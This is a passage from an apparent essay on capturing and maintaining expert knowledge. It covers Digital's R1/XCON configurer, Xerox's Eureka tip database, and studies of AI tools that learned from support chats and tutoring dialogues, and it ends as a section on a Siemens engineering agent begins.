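Digital put R1 to regular use in January 1980. By April it had configured over 300 more orders, and experts had rejected only nine of the results. But from May to December, as R1 spread to all of Digital's American assembly plants, staff there filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes: wrong facts in the database, wrong rules, missing rules, typing errors in entering the order, and confusion by the person reporting. If each report concerned one problem, the program or its database was at fault in roughly 24% of orders (three-fifths of 40%). Many people at Digital had expected at least 90% of orders to be correct by then. McDermott attributed the shortfall to inexperience, since R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

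The system improved a great deal. According to Middlesex University's course notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon*, by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving Digital about $25 million a year. Teaching material from the University of Auckland reports that Digital itself claimed to save about $40 million a year by avoiding mistakes, and that the system had cost many millions to develop. Such estimates depend on guessing how many mistakes people would have made, which may be why they differ so much. A safer conclusion is that Digital thought the system well worth having, since it kept paying to extend it for years.

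### What the technical editor did next

When R1 went into use, Digital made the technical editor for the VAX-11/780 the program's "supervisor". The editor, who had previously drawn the diagrams, now checked the ones R1 produced. Correct diagrams went to the assembly technicians. The editor reported errors in the component data to an engineer at Digital, and errors in the rules to McDermott, who visited once a month. Supervisors at other plants also checked R1's output and filled in problem reports.

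This is the reviewer's position that Bainbridge described, and it worked well for a while because the supervisors had learned to judge configurations by producing them. R1 depended on that ability, since its maintainers learned of its mistakes mainly from the reports. Even in the first year, though, about a fifth of the reports were mistaken. R1's diagrams were also more detailed than any human configurer's, so the supervisors were checking some work they had never had to do themselves.

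If a supervisor at Digital approved a diagram with an error, technicians could still discover some mistakes during assembly, such as a board that didn't fit into a box or a cable that was too short.

### Six thousand rules

McDermott wrote in 1980 that refining and extending a system like R1 was "quite easy". Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, found a program that performed satisfactorily but was becoming more and more difficult to change. In between, it had grown enormously:

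| Date | Approximate number of rules |
|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after rewriting | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

About half the rules changed every year. For 6,200 rules that means some 3,100 a year, or 60 a week.

Only part of the growth came from knowledge that McDermott's interviews had missed. Of the 350 or so rules that R1 gained in the second half of 1980, about 100 filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed. The others did work that nobody had asked for at the start. In July, for example, a plant manager complained that R1 added the missing parts to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building it. The plants assembled what they could and contacted the customer about the rest, so for a fifth of all orders R1's diagram showed a machine that nobody was going to build.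 McDermott and two Digital engineers changed the program to configure these orders a second time without the added parts. Another 100 rules let R1 follow special guidelines for customers who bought many similar machines, and 100 more dealt with the layout of the customer's room. Meanwhile, Digital extended R1 to another VAX model, and its engineers kept producing new components.

In early 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language. The work took about four person-months, and the new program did slightly more than the old one with a third fewer rules. Some of the reduction came from the new language, but about 150 rules disappeared because the team could now see that many of them overlapped, or that one general rule would replace several. McDermott inferred that a program built up piece by piece becomes hard for people to follow, and that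 R1 would probably need rewriting more than once.

The preference for specific rules made each repair simple, but it may also have added to the difficulty. Rule C in the power-supply example changes what happens to a unibus adaptor without altering rule A, so a maintainer who reads only rule A will misunderstand what the program does. According to McDermott, such surprises were rare in 1980 because most rules affected only their own subtask. But a maintainer in 1987 had eight times as many rules to consider. Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it.

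### The people needed to keep it right

By December 1980 Digital had a group of 12 looking after R1. Besides the manager, three people collected data on components, five maintained and extended the rules, and three worked on getting information to and from the rest of the company. The programmers needed about three months to become proficient in R1's language. Polit recalls that the group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could manage alone. Digital later set up a training programme of 14 weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system, because experts go on learning and somebody has to teach the system the same things.

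The backplane constraint shows why this work needed more than a list of rules. A rule can forbid a nine-slot backplane in the second and third places without recording why. If Digital had brought out a box with a single, larger regulator, an engineer who knew about the two regulators would have seen that the restriction no longer applied, while someone who had only the rule would have kept following it and wasted the space. An expert worked out the rule for one set of equipment and can work out a new one when the equipment changes.

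Digital was still designing computers, so it always had engineers who knew the machines, but it needed other people to turn that knowledge into rules week after week. Campbell's could keep using its specialist's answers after he left because its cookers did not change. If it had installed a new model of cooker, it would have found out what knowledge it had lost when he left.

An agent skill removes part of Digital's expense, because nobody needs three months of training to edit plain English. An engineer could correct the backplane instruction directly, but somebody would still have to check that the new sentence did not contradict another instruction in the folder.

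### Why companies gave up their expert systems

Many companies never built a system with 6,000 rules. *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) looked back at the first wave of commercial systems after the excitement had passed. Analysts had predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that. Several well-publicised applications had been pure hype, and large companies had cut back, although others were still enthusiastic and building systems.

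Many of the systems were short-lived. Gill found that the most important reasons seemed to be that users did not accept the system, or that the company could not keep its developers, had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or changed its priorities. Technical failure and poor returns were generally not the cause. MYCIN's retirement fits this pattern.

Losing a system's developers matters for the same reason as losing its expert. The developers knew why the rules took the form they did, and a company that loses both them and the expert has nobody left who can safely change the system. A system on a stable subject might still run for years, since it seldom needs changing. Digital avoided the problem by hiring and training people specifically for maintenance, which made sense for a program that handled tens of thousands of orders. A firm with one small expert system would have found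 the cost much harder to justify.

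## Xerox repair technicians and their shared database of tips

Digital paid a group of 12 to keep R1 up to date with its computers. At Xerox in the 1980s, the technicians who repaired photocopiers did a similar job for one another without pay, mostly by talking about work over breakfast and lunch. The company knew little about this until Julian Orr, an anthropologist at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), began to study them. According to Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Orr first took the three-week training course on the 1075, a $55,000 copier, to be able to follow what the technicians said. Xerox had designed the 1075 for fewer than 40,000 copies a month, but some customers made six or seven times as many, and the machine soon failed in ways nobody had foreseen.

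### When the error codes were wrong

Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, drew on Orr's fieldwork to argue that the way people work usually differs fundamentally from the way their employers describe it. Officially, a technician looked up the copier's error code in the manual and adjusted or replaced the parts listed there. One of Orr's cases, described in Brown and Duguid's *Balancing Act* (2000), involved a recently installed copier that had never worked properly and showed a different error code each time it crashed. The technician followed the procedure for each code, but the crashes continued, and the codes made no sense taken together.

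A technician who could not explain a copier's fault called in a specialist, who could not explain it either. The two men spent the afternoon running the copier until it crashed, noting its state, and telling each other about similar faults they had met. Late in the day, one of these accounts fitted everything they had seen, and they worked out the repair. Other technicians in the group soon knew the story too.

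Orr called such accounts war stories, and one that he recorded shows how an error code could mislead. The 1075 had four parts called dicorotrons, which managed the electric fields that put the image on the paper. In early machines, a short circuit in a dicorotron burned out a circuit board. Xerox redesigned the board to survive the short, but the short then cut off the power supply instead. The copier crashed and, on restarting, displayed the code E053. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace, but not the dicorotrons. Occasionally a second code, F066, also appeared, and its entry did lead to the dicorotrons. The man who told the story had spent four hours on the fault with a colleague before they saw an F066, checked the dicorotrons and found a dead one.

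Each procedure in the manual was a decision tree that started from the error code, and no branch covered the possibility that the code was misleading. A technician who followed the tree would have kept replacing good parts. The two men suspected the code because the repairs it called for had no effect. Of the six parts of expertise, the manual included steps but left out limits. It also lacked upkeep, since the new board had changed what E053 could mean.

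Xerox had deliberately left the reasons out of its repair manuals. After the Vietnam War ended, fewer technicians arrived with military training, and the company planned to hire less skilled people and give them instructions instead of explanations. It soon dropped the hiring plan but kept the manuals. Technicians who used them tried to work out what each test was for. They did value the circuit diagrams, which let them trace a fault from cause to effect. But managers judged service by whether it followed the manual. One technician kept a clean copy to show the quality inspectors and a private sheet of tips to work from.

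### From an expert system to Eureka

PARC's first attempt to help was an expert system. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, describe a program that would run on a technician's laptop and diagnose faults. Technicians who saw the program in 1991 called it ingenious but said they would have little use for it, because it covered only common faults that they could already fix. They wanted help with faults that had no standard solution. The PARC team knew from Orr's work that technicians often solved such faults themselves and told their colleagues.

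Orr's group had about a dozen members, while Xerox employed some 25,000 technicians worldwide. Because the groups were far apart, people spent hours on problems that another group had already solved. The team therefore gave up on the expert system and planned Eureka, a database that the technicians would write.

Managers at headquarters rejected the idea. Olivier Raiman, its main advocate at PARC, took it to Xerox's French company, which was willing to share the cost. Technicians in France could reach the database through Minitel, the national network of text terminals. Raiman's team worked with the country's most experienced technicians, known as "tigers", whose job already included advising others. The team often changed the software overnight in response to their comments.

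A tip reached the database in four steps:

1. A technician who had solved an unfamiliar fault wrote it up under three headings: problem, cause and solution.
2. A local expert on that kind of machine went through the draft with the technician, and they improved it together.
3. Technicians and engineers responsible for the product line accepted or rejected the tip, removed duplicates and called in specialists to settle doubts.
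4. The accepted tip went into the database under its author's name, and any technician could search for it.

Here is one of them, reworded:

```
PROBLEM   Xerox coated paper jams when fed from Tray 3, and the copier
          displays a message that the paper is too narrow.
CAUSE     The paper is too flat or has its curl the wrong way up. The sheet
          goes in crooked and is still crooked when it reaches the sensor.
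SOLUTION  Load this paper with the curl down, although our training taught
          the opposite. Show the customer how to check the curl. As a last
          resort, treat the paper path with antistatic fluid, which lasts
          for 10,000 to 15,000 copies.
AUTHOR    [name, employee number and district]
```

Like E053, the message about narrow paper is misleading, but here the reader learns that before starting work. The cause given in the tip is the kind of reason that MYCIN's rules left out. Knowing it, a technician can deal with a case that the tip does not mention, such as crooked feeding from another tray. The solution also corrects the official training, a correction that a technician could not have made in the manual.

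Xerox offered to pay for tips. The technicians who helped design the system refused because they expected payment to bring in many poor tips. They asked for their names on the tips instead, and Whalen and Bobrow concluded that reputation was the strongest motive for contributing. One veteran had stopped making suggestions years earlier, after the company published his idea under the name of the person who had taken his phone call.

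### What Eureka saved

The French team gave an early version of Eureka to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians who did not have it. After two months, the Eureka group had spent about 10% less on parts and about 10% less time on repairs. The groups did not differ significantly on Xerox's other measures, including interrupted calls and return visits. If technicians had saved time by leaving jobs half done, return visits would probably have risen.

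The trial was small and short, and its participants were not randomly assigned. The designers picked the 40 users and then matched the others to them. The users also knew that they were trying something new. Both factors may have exaggerated Eureka's benefits. Xerox France was convinced, however, and gave Eureka to all 1,300 of its technicians. Its service costs and times went from average or worse for Europe to 5 to 20% better than average, depending on the product. There was no comparison group for this rollout, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to Eureka.

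Later figures were lower than the trial's. Canada, which launched its version in 1997, reported maintenance savings of 5 to 8%. Tom Ruddy, a manager in Xerox's customer service division, estimated in destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally* that technicians saved about 5% on call time and 5% on materials. He also said they knew the fault at once on 80% of calls. If the 5% time saving is an average over all calls and comes entirely from the other 20%, Eureka shortened those calls by about 25%, or by less if difficult calls take longer than easy ones. A reduction of that size is plausible for a job on which two people could spend four hours replacing the wrong parts.

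The best-known figure for Eureka, its estimated savings, is also the least reliable. Brown and Duguid reported in 2000 that it had saved an estimated $100 million. Whalen and Bobrow put the savings at over $100 million for the dozen years from 1994. Unless the second figure is well over $100 million, the two estimates imply that nearly all the savings had come by 2000, even though Eureka launched in the United States only in 1998 and use spread slowly there at first. People inside Xerox produced all these estimates. The company also expected technicians to write and check tips on top of their normal workload, so it paid nothing extra for that time.

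Xerox had a further reason to publicise Eureka: it sold the system as a product, as Cox (2007) notes in *Reproducing Knowledge*. Cox also quotes a public relations firm that Xerox hired in 1996 to improve its reputation, which advised the company to promote PARC's research. He accepts that Eureka worked and saved a lot of money, and the French trial, despite its faults, also suggests this. A saving of around 5% is easier to believe than the total in dollars.

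### Why the tips stayed correct

Eureka had far more builders than most expert systems, so their departures were less likely to end it. Within a year of its launch across France, about one in five technicians (some 260 people) had contributed, and they were adding roughly one approved tip a day. By 2000 the worldwide database held about 30,000 records.

More important, the technicians who wrote the tips still repaired copiers. A technician who followed a wrong tip found out the same day, because the paper still jammed. Each tip carried its author's name, so the technician could ask the author what had gone wrong. Unlike at Digital, the people who discovered the errors also understood them and wrote the corrections. The freight company's claims handlers could do the same only if they still settled some claims themselves and could edit the agent skill.

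Trust also depended on who wrote a tip. Technicians doubted information from headquarters until someone they knew had confirmed it. In the United States, Xerox ignored the team's proposal to have experienced users travel and demonstrate the system, and instead sent CD-ROMs to field managers to hand out. Use grew slowly until technicians began recommending the system to each other.

PARC helped the technicians keep Eureka going by running the computers, and Xerox was still increasing its funding for the system in 2002. But the company never set up a way to transfer corrections from the database to its manuals. A technician might therefore find the right instruction for Tray 3 in Eureka while the training still taught the wrong one.

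### What a tip leaves out

Orr noticed that whenever he told people about the stories, they said somebody should put them in a database. Cox argues that much was lost when Xerox did so. In the original stories, two or more people worked out a diagnosis together, and a listener who looked puzzled got more detail. A technician writes a tip after solving the fault. The afternoon with the crashing copier could have produced a tip for the next technician, but Eureka could not have replaced the specialist that day, because nobody had yet found the answer.

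The database also left out most of what the technicians knew about customers. About half the faults came from misuse, and the technicians had a saying, "fix the customer, not the machine." They knew which offices ran a copier too hard and who could describe a fault accurately. One technician began a call by looking through the bin beside the copier, because the spoiled copies there showed what was really wrong. Cox slightly overstates the case in describing Eureka's contents as strictly technical, since the tip about coated paper includes advice on teaching the customer. But knowledge of one particular office is close to Collins's collective knowledge, and would be of little use to a technician in another country.

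Another PARC project helped technicians keep talking to each other. In the early 1990s a district manager in Colorado gave technicians two-way radios, and Orr worked with them on the system for six months. They used the radios to diagnose faults and train newcomers, and managers agreed not to listen. Xerox then asked for savings it could measure in dollars, decided it could employ fewer technicians, and bought cheaper radios with a shorter range. Even so, one technician later called the radios and Eureka the two best things the company had ever given them.

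Eureka's tips are written for technicians who can already repair copiers. The tip about coated paper, for example, does not explain where the sensor is or how to recognise a crooked sheet. The French trial could not show whether the system built that ability, because Xerox measured time, parts and calls, not how well technicians diagnosed faults that no tip described. One user did say that studying other people's solutions had improved his skills.

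Xerox's telephone operators show what happens when the reader lacks that background. Brown and Duguid (2002), in *On Learning and Knowledge*, describe a service centre where operators tried to solve simple faults by telephone before sending a technician. Operators had once learned from technicians, who rang in for their next job and explained how trivial the last one had been. New communications equipment ended those calls. The company replaced the calls with an expert system, separate from Eureka, that gave operators questions to read out and then searched for a solution. Operators did not understand the questions, and customers could hear that they were reading from a screen and asked for a technician anyway.

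Jack Whalen, who also worked on Eureka, studied the centre and found two operators whose answers were especially reliable. One had eight years' experience. The other had been there barely four months and had only a high-school diploma, but her desk faced the veteran's. She listened to his calls, copied his questions, collected the same manuals and asked him to demonstrate anything she did not understand on the office copier. Whalen's team advised the company to seat operators where they could overhear one another and to bring in technicians to take some of the calls. The operators became competent in about the time it would have taken to plan a training course.

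## Call-centre agents and maths tutors: learning from what experts do

The new operator at Xerox learned mostly by overhearing the veteran's calls, so she could copy questions he might never have thought to mention. Call centres now store millions of such conversations, and a language model can learn from all of them. Two recent research projects, one in technical support and one in maths tutoring, used a model to infer expertise from recorded work instead of interviewing the experts.

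### What surgeons leave out

Researchers can measure how much an interview about surgery misses, because an operation has steps they can count. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five described it with instruments and visual aids. The tenth went through cognitive task analysis, a structured interview about the steps of a procedure and the decisions behind them.

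The unaided surgeons left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. The one structured interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the surgeons' own.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) concerns another emergency procedure, the cricothyrotomy, which opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and compared what they taught with a list of 46 steps drawn from interviews with three other surgeons.

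| Kind of step | Number on the list | Share the experts left out, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. When a trained interviewer later questioned the same three people, they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, state as a general rule that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Both surgical studies fit the rule, but they are small. In the second, three experts each had five decisions to mention, so the 73% omission rate amounts to about 11 of 15. The true share could be higher, because the list of decisions came from interviews and would lack anything that no surgeon can put into words.

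The usual explanation is that practice makes the steps automatic, so experts no longer notice them. Clancey's physicians had the same trouble with reasons, following rules they could not justify. It is less clear how much the omissions harm learners. Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier tests of training based on structured interviews had changed both the design and the content of the teaching, so nobody could tell which had helped.

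### A model trained on support chats

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied human technical support agents at a large company that sells business software to small American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and they answered customers by text chat. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong.

The best workers tended to ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. They were also good at calming angry customers and explaining complicated things simply. These skills are hard to write down as rules. For example, the right number of questions depends on the answers.

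To pass these abilities on, a separate firm built a tool by further training GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on the company's past chats. Labels on the chats recorded whether the worker had solved the problem, how long it had taken, and whether the company considered that worker a top performer. The firm then trained the model to favour replies that showed empathy, offered the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

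In *The Economics of Generative AI* (2024), Brynjolfsson and Li contrast the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules came from interviews, with later systems that learn from examples. In the call centre, nobody had to ask the top performers what they did. Because the model was trained on both successful and unsuccessful chats, it could in principle pick up differences that none of the workers had noticed, much as comparing working and failed lasers revealed the short wire.

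Once installed, the tool read each chat as it happened and suggested replies to the worker, along with links to internal documents. The right suggestion could depend on something the customer had said several messages earlier. Suppose a customer cannot track an employee's hours during business trips. If the customer has mentioned using the premium version of the software, the feature should work, and the worker needs to find the fault. With the standard version, the customer has to upgrade.

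Workers could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it, and on average they followed 38% of suggestions. The model suggested nothing when its training data had too few examples of a problem.

What the model learned is spread across its billions of numerical parameters, whereas an agent skill is a document that anyone can open. A manager could read the model's individual suggestions, but could not look up its rule for when to stop asking questions or correct that rule by editing a sentence.

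### Who became faster

The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 workers, of whom 1,636 received the tool, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Apart from a pilot with about 50 people, the company did not assign the tool at random, but the timing depended a good deal on scheduling. Each worker first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people ran these sessions. Managers sent members of the same team at different times to keep enough of them free to answer customers. As a result, for several months some members of a team had the tool and others did not.

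Brynjolfsson and colleagues used this staggered rollout to separate the effect of the tool from everything else. In simplified form, their equation is:

chats resolved per hour = month + worker + experience + β × tool + error

"Month" stands for anything that affected everybody at once, such as tax season. "Worker" stands for lasting differences between people, and "experience" for time in the job. "Tool" is 1 if the worker had access that month and 0 otherwise, so β is the tool's contribution. In an invented example, a worker goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved chats an hour after getting the tool, while similar colleagues without it go from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same months. The tool's contribution is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 chats an hour.

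Workers with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour, against 1.7 for those who never received it. The adjustment matters because the first group was already resolving 2.0 before the tool arrived. After the adjustments, β was 0.30 chats an hour, a gain of 15%. The 22 pilot workers whom the researchers could identify showed an effect of similar size, which is some reassurance that managers' choices did not produce the result.

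The gain came from speed, as the average chat became 3.7 minutes shorter and workers handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customers' satisfaction ratings hardly changed.

The least able fifth of workers, as measured by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings, resolved 36% more chats an hour with the tool, while the most able fifth resolved no more than before. Workers with less than a month in the job gained a great deal, while those with over a year gained nothing. New workers who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 chats an hour after two months, a rate others took eight to ten months to reach.

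This is the pattern to expect if the model was passing on the best workers' methods, since those workers already had them. The wording of chats is also consistent with this. The less able workers changed how they wrote more than the others, and their messages became more like those of the most able, though part of this may reflect changes in what customers were asking about.

With the tool, the most able workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The suggestions may have distracted them. They may also have sent adequate suggestions when they could have written something better, and by the end they were following suggestions about as often as everyone else. Both losses were small, but they fell on the people a company would most naturally choose as reviewers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer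 service, also reports evidence that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

### When the software went down

A worker who is faster with a tool may just depend on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasoned that if the tool was eroding people's competence, they would do worse without it than before they had it. They could test this because the software occasionally failed, for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from the usual 30 to 40% to almost 100%.

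The researchers found that chats were 10 to 15% shorter while the software was working than before the workers had it, and this reduction appeared as soon as they got it. During the large outages, chats were 15 to 25% shorter than before they had the tool.

Workers seem to have kept at least part of the gain when the tool was switched off. The evidence is too weak to conclude that they worked better without it, because outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have brought different kinds of problems on those days.

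When an outage came one month after workers got the tool, they were hardly faster than before they had it. When one came after three months, they were clearly faster, even without the tool's suggestions. This pattern is consistent with learning, since workers who purely depended on the tool would have shown no gain during any outage.

To study how people learned, the researchers grouped them by how closely they had followed suggestions in their first month. The close followers were much faster during outages. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no improvement during outages, even after long access to the tool. New workers usually speed up with experience, but this suggests that experience alone doesn't explain the result. However, people chose how much to follow the tool, and the close followers may have been quicker learners to begin with.

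The outage test is good evidence that working with AI doesn't always deskill people. It probably helped that the workers still read every customer message, decided what to send, and saw how the customer responded. They also rejected most of the suggestions, and in about a third of chats they received none. The claims handler in the freight example, who approves finished letters, would get much less practice.

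The test also provides little evidence about the people Bainbridge worried about, experienced operators who lose an ability they already have. The gains came mainly from newer and weaker workers, who had the most to learn. The researchers split the outage results by how closely workers followed suggestions, not by skill, so we can't tell how the top performers managed without the tool. They measured chat length because the data did not record which individual chats ended in a solution. An outage of a few hours also shows only what people remember after using the tool the day before, not what they would remember after six months without it.

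### Steps derived from tutoring sessions

The support tool improved people's work without producing a written account of what it had learned. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to put expertise into writing, which is closer to what the author of an agent skill needs.

The study used 700 real maths tutoring dialogues with children in the first five years of American primary school. Each dialogue stopped where the child made a mistake. In one, the child is told that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and answers that he has 10 left. The original tutor, a novice, called this a good try and awarded a point. An earlier research team had asked expert teachers how they would have replied, and the expert in this case proposed drawing 4 cookies and erasing the 3 that Mike ate.

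That earlier team had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and had turned their answers into three steps. Cho and colleagues now gave 320 of the dialogues, with both the novice and the expert replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to extract the thinking process of the experts. Here are the two results, shortened:

The interviews with maths tutors produced three steps for responding to a student's error. The tutor first infers the type of error, such as a guess, a careless slip or a misreading. The tutor then chooses a strategy, such as asking a question, giving a hint or simplifying the problem, and identifies the intention behind it, such as to motivate, diagnose or correct.

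FROM THE DIALOGUES
1. Identify the mistake.
2. Acknowledge the student's effort.
3. Clarify the concept.
4. Ask probing questions.
5. Give a corrective example.
6. Encourage another attempt.
7. Check for understanding.
8. End with positive reinforcement.
```

The researchers made two more versions for comparison. For one, GPT-4o wrote the steps from general knowledge, without any dialogues. For the other, it was given the dialogues but had to keep to three steps, as the interviewed tutors had.

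In the first study, GPT-4o replied to 122 mistakes that had not been used to produce the steps, using each set of steps in turn or no guidance. In the second, the replies came from people on an online panel who had never tutored maths. The researchers randomly assigned them to the same five kinds of guidance and kept 85 to 99 people in each group. Each person saw three worked examples and then replied to five mistakes.

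GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, meaning how well they led the child to find the error without giving away the answer, and for how caring they were. In the first study, it also scored how human they sounded. The overall score is the average.

| Guidance | Study 1: model's replies, points above no guidance | Study 2: novices' replies, points below the experts' |
|---|---|---|
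| None | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Steps from general knowledge | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Steps from dialogues, limited to three | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Steps from dialogues, no limit | 0.72 | −0.09 (slightly above the experts) |

The unrestricted steps from the dialogues did best in both studies, beating the steps from the interviews by 0.25 points in the first and 0.52 in the second. The estimates for the novices are uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, so the second study does not show that a few minutes of reading made novices as good as experts.

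Most of the advantage came from how the replies were phrased. Higher scores for caring account for about three-fifths of the lead over the interview steps in the first study and about four-fifths in the second. Neither study found a statistically significant difference in usefulness. The second of the eight steps was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is easy to do. About 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% in the group whose steps came from general knowledge.

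### Do the scores measure good tutoring?

The judge scored the experts' own replies only 0.04 points higher than those GPT-4o wrote without guidance. Replies that followed the steps derived from the experts' replies scored well above the experts' own. This may be partly because the experts were less consistent, as their scores varied more from one dialogue to the next. The judge may also give higher scores to replies that contain praise, which an experienced teacher might use more sparingly.

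Cho and colleagues checked the judge against eight people with an average of almost three years' experience of tutoring maths, who rated 40 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means that two raters put the replies in the same order and 0 means no relation, the judge and the tutors agreed at 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. The main results held when Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, did the marking. But agreement was lower on usefulness, which matters more for learning, and nobody measured whether any child learned more. The experts wrote their replies afterwards, so the children never saw them. The support tool, by contrast, had learned from chats whose outcome the company knew.

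The scores are limited evidence for the value of the derived steps, because GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall when the researchers instead gave it a college's general tips on correcting students kindly, written for tutors of any subject. The derived steps scored 0.4 points higher for usefulness, while the tips scored higher for caring. In a second run that drew on all 420 training dialogues, the derived steps also scored higher overall. The dialogues do seem to contain something about teaching maths that general advice lacks, although the interviews had captured much of it too.

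The comparison with the interviews was also somewhat unequal. The three interview steps list about ten strategies and ten intentions, so a beginner still has to decide what to do, whereas the eight derived steps are instructions. A fairer test of what experts can put into words would have asked the same four tutors to write advice for a beginner.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers repeated the first study with others. Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024, did worse with the steps it derived from dialogues than with the interview steps. Two models from 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better with the derived steps, as GPT-4o had. But with these newer models, steps written without any dialogues did about as well as the derived steps.

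So a capable model may not have needed the recordings for this task. There is a great deal of writing about how to correct a child's arithmetic kindly, and the newer models had presumably learned from it. This weakens the claim that the recordings let the model uncover what the tutors knew but could not put into words. Recordings should matter more for knowledge that belongs to one company, such as which version of its software can track hours on a business trip.

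### What recordings leave out

A recording shows what an expert did, but several reasons may fit the same action. The teacher who suggested drawing the cookies may have thought that the child had misread "eats", or may start every young child with a picture. A tutor who knew the reason could tell whether to do the same with an older pupil. GPT-4o gave a reason for most of its eight steps, such as that acknowledging effort keeps the atmosphere positive. These reasons are the model's guesses, and Cho and colleagues did not ask the experts to confirm them. The support tool suggested replies to its users without giving reasons for them.

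The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) warns that people trained to link actions to conditions in this way typically acquire an ability that does not transfer, because they have not learned the reasons or how to recognise the conditions for themselves. The gains during outages show that the support workers did learn something they could use without the tool, but not whether it would carry over to a new product.

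The derived steps also left out a distinction that was present in the interviews. The tutors began by asking whether the child had guessed, slipped or misunderstood, because the answer affects what to do next. In the eight steps, the tutor identifies the mistake and then follows the same sequence whatever kind of mistake it is. Of the six parts of expertise, the recordings gave the novices clearer steps, while the interviews preserved more of the strategy.

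Rare cases also cause trouble, because recordings contain few of them. At the software company, two topics (payroll and taxes, and account access) made up half of all chats, and 16 topics made up over 90%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool shortened chats on the most common topics by about 10%, on moderately rare ones by 14% and on the rarest by 11%. Workers already knew how to handle common requests such as password resets, so the tool could add little. It was trained on enough examples of moderately rare topics to help workers who had seen hardly any. It had few examples of the rarest topics, such as international tax treaties, and sometimes gave no suggestion.

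That silence was useful because the worker could tell from it that the tool had reached its limits. An agent skill made from the same chats would need an explicit instruction to stop and ask a person. Its author would also need to know which cases call for this, and that is hard to learn from the chats because they contain so few of them.

Text chat also suits this method because the model gets nearly the same information as the worker. By contrast, the Xerox technician who looked through the bin beside the copier left no record of it, so a model trained on the technician's written reports would learn the diagnosis but not the habit that led to it.

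### Who supplied the expertise and who gained

The top performers provided many of the examples that trained the support tool but gained least from it. Newer workers became faster. Fewer of them quit, although the company may have given the tool first to people it expected to stay. Customers were politer to the staff and asked for a manager about a quarter less often. The researchers roughly estimated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work.

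The researchers had no data on individual pay. Managers told them bonuses made up about 20 to 40% of a typical worker's earnings and depended on targets for speed and problems solved. They thought the tool might have raised bonuses, but added that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them. If that happened, top performers who had become no faster would face a harder target, partly because colleagues had learned methods from their chats.

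The arrangement could also damage the tool, because as the best workers send more suggested replies, the chats used to train the next version contain fewer of their own solutions. The researchers found no sign of decline during their study, since people who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as people who received earlier ones. But the study was short and the product was stable. If the product changed quickly, a model trained on old chats might keep recommending methods that no longer worked.

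Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may need to pay people for supplying good examples. Xerox's technicians turned down money for their tips and asked to be credited by name, but a suggestion drawn from thousands of chats, unlike one distilled from a single employee's files, has no single author to credit. One manager told the researchers that some call centres already have their strongest staff review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. This would give the experts a recognised part in maintaining the tool. If it became their whole job, though, they would stop answering customers, which is how they learned to recognise bad suggestions.

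## Engineers' judgment written down at Siemens and Meta

Steps drawn from the maths tutors' replies scored better than steps drawn from interviews with them. But researchers at Siemens, the German engineering company, built a working agent from two interviews.

*How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert Domain Knowledge* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues, 2026) describes Siemens software that tries out many versions of a design, for example to find a car battery pack that is both light and stiff. An engineer then plots the results to choose between the designs. Choosing a useful plot takes experience, so less experienced users took up a lot of the specialists' time. The researchers interviewed one expert in the software and one in data visualisation, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They asked how the experts usually worked and gave them example tasks to talk through.

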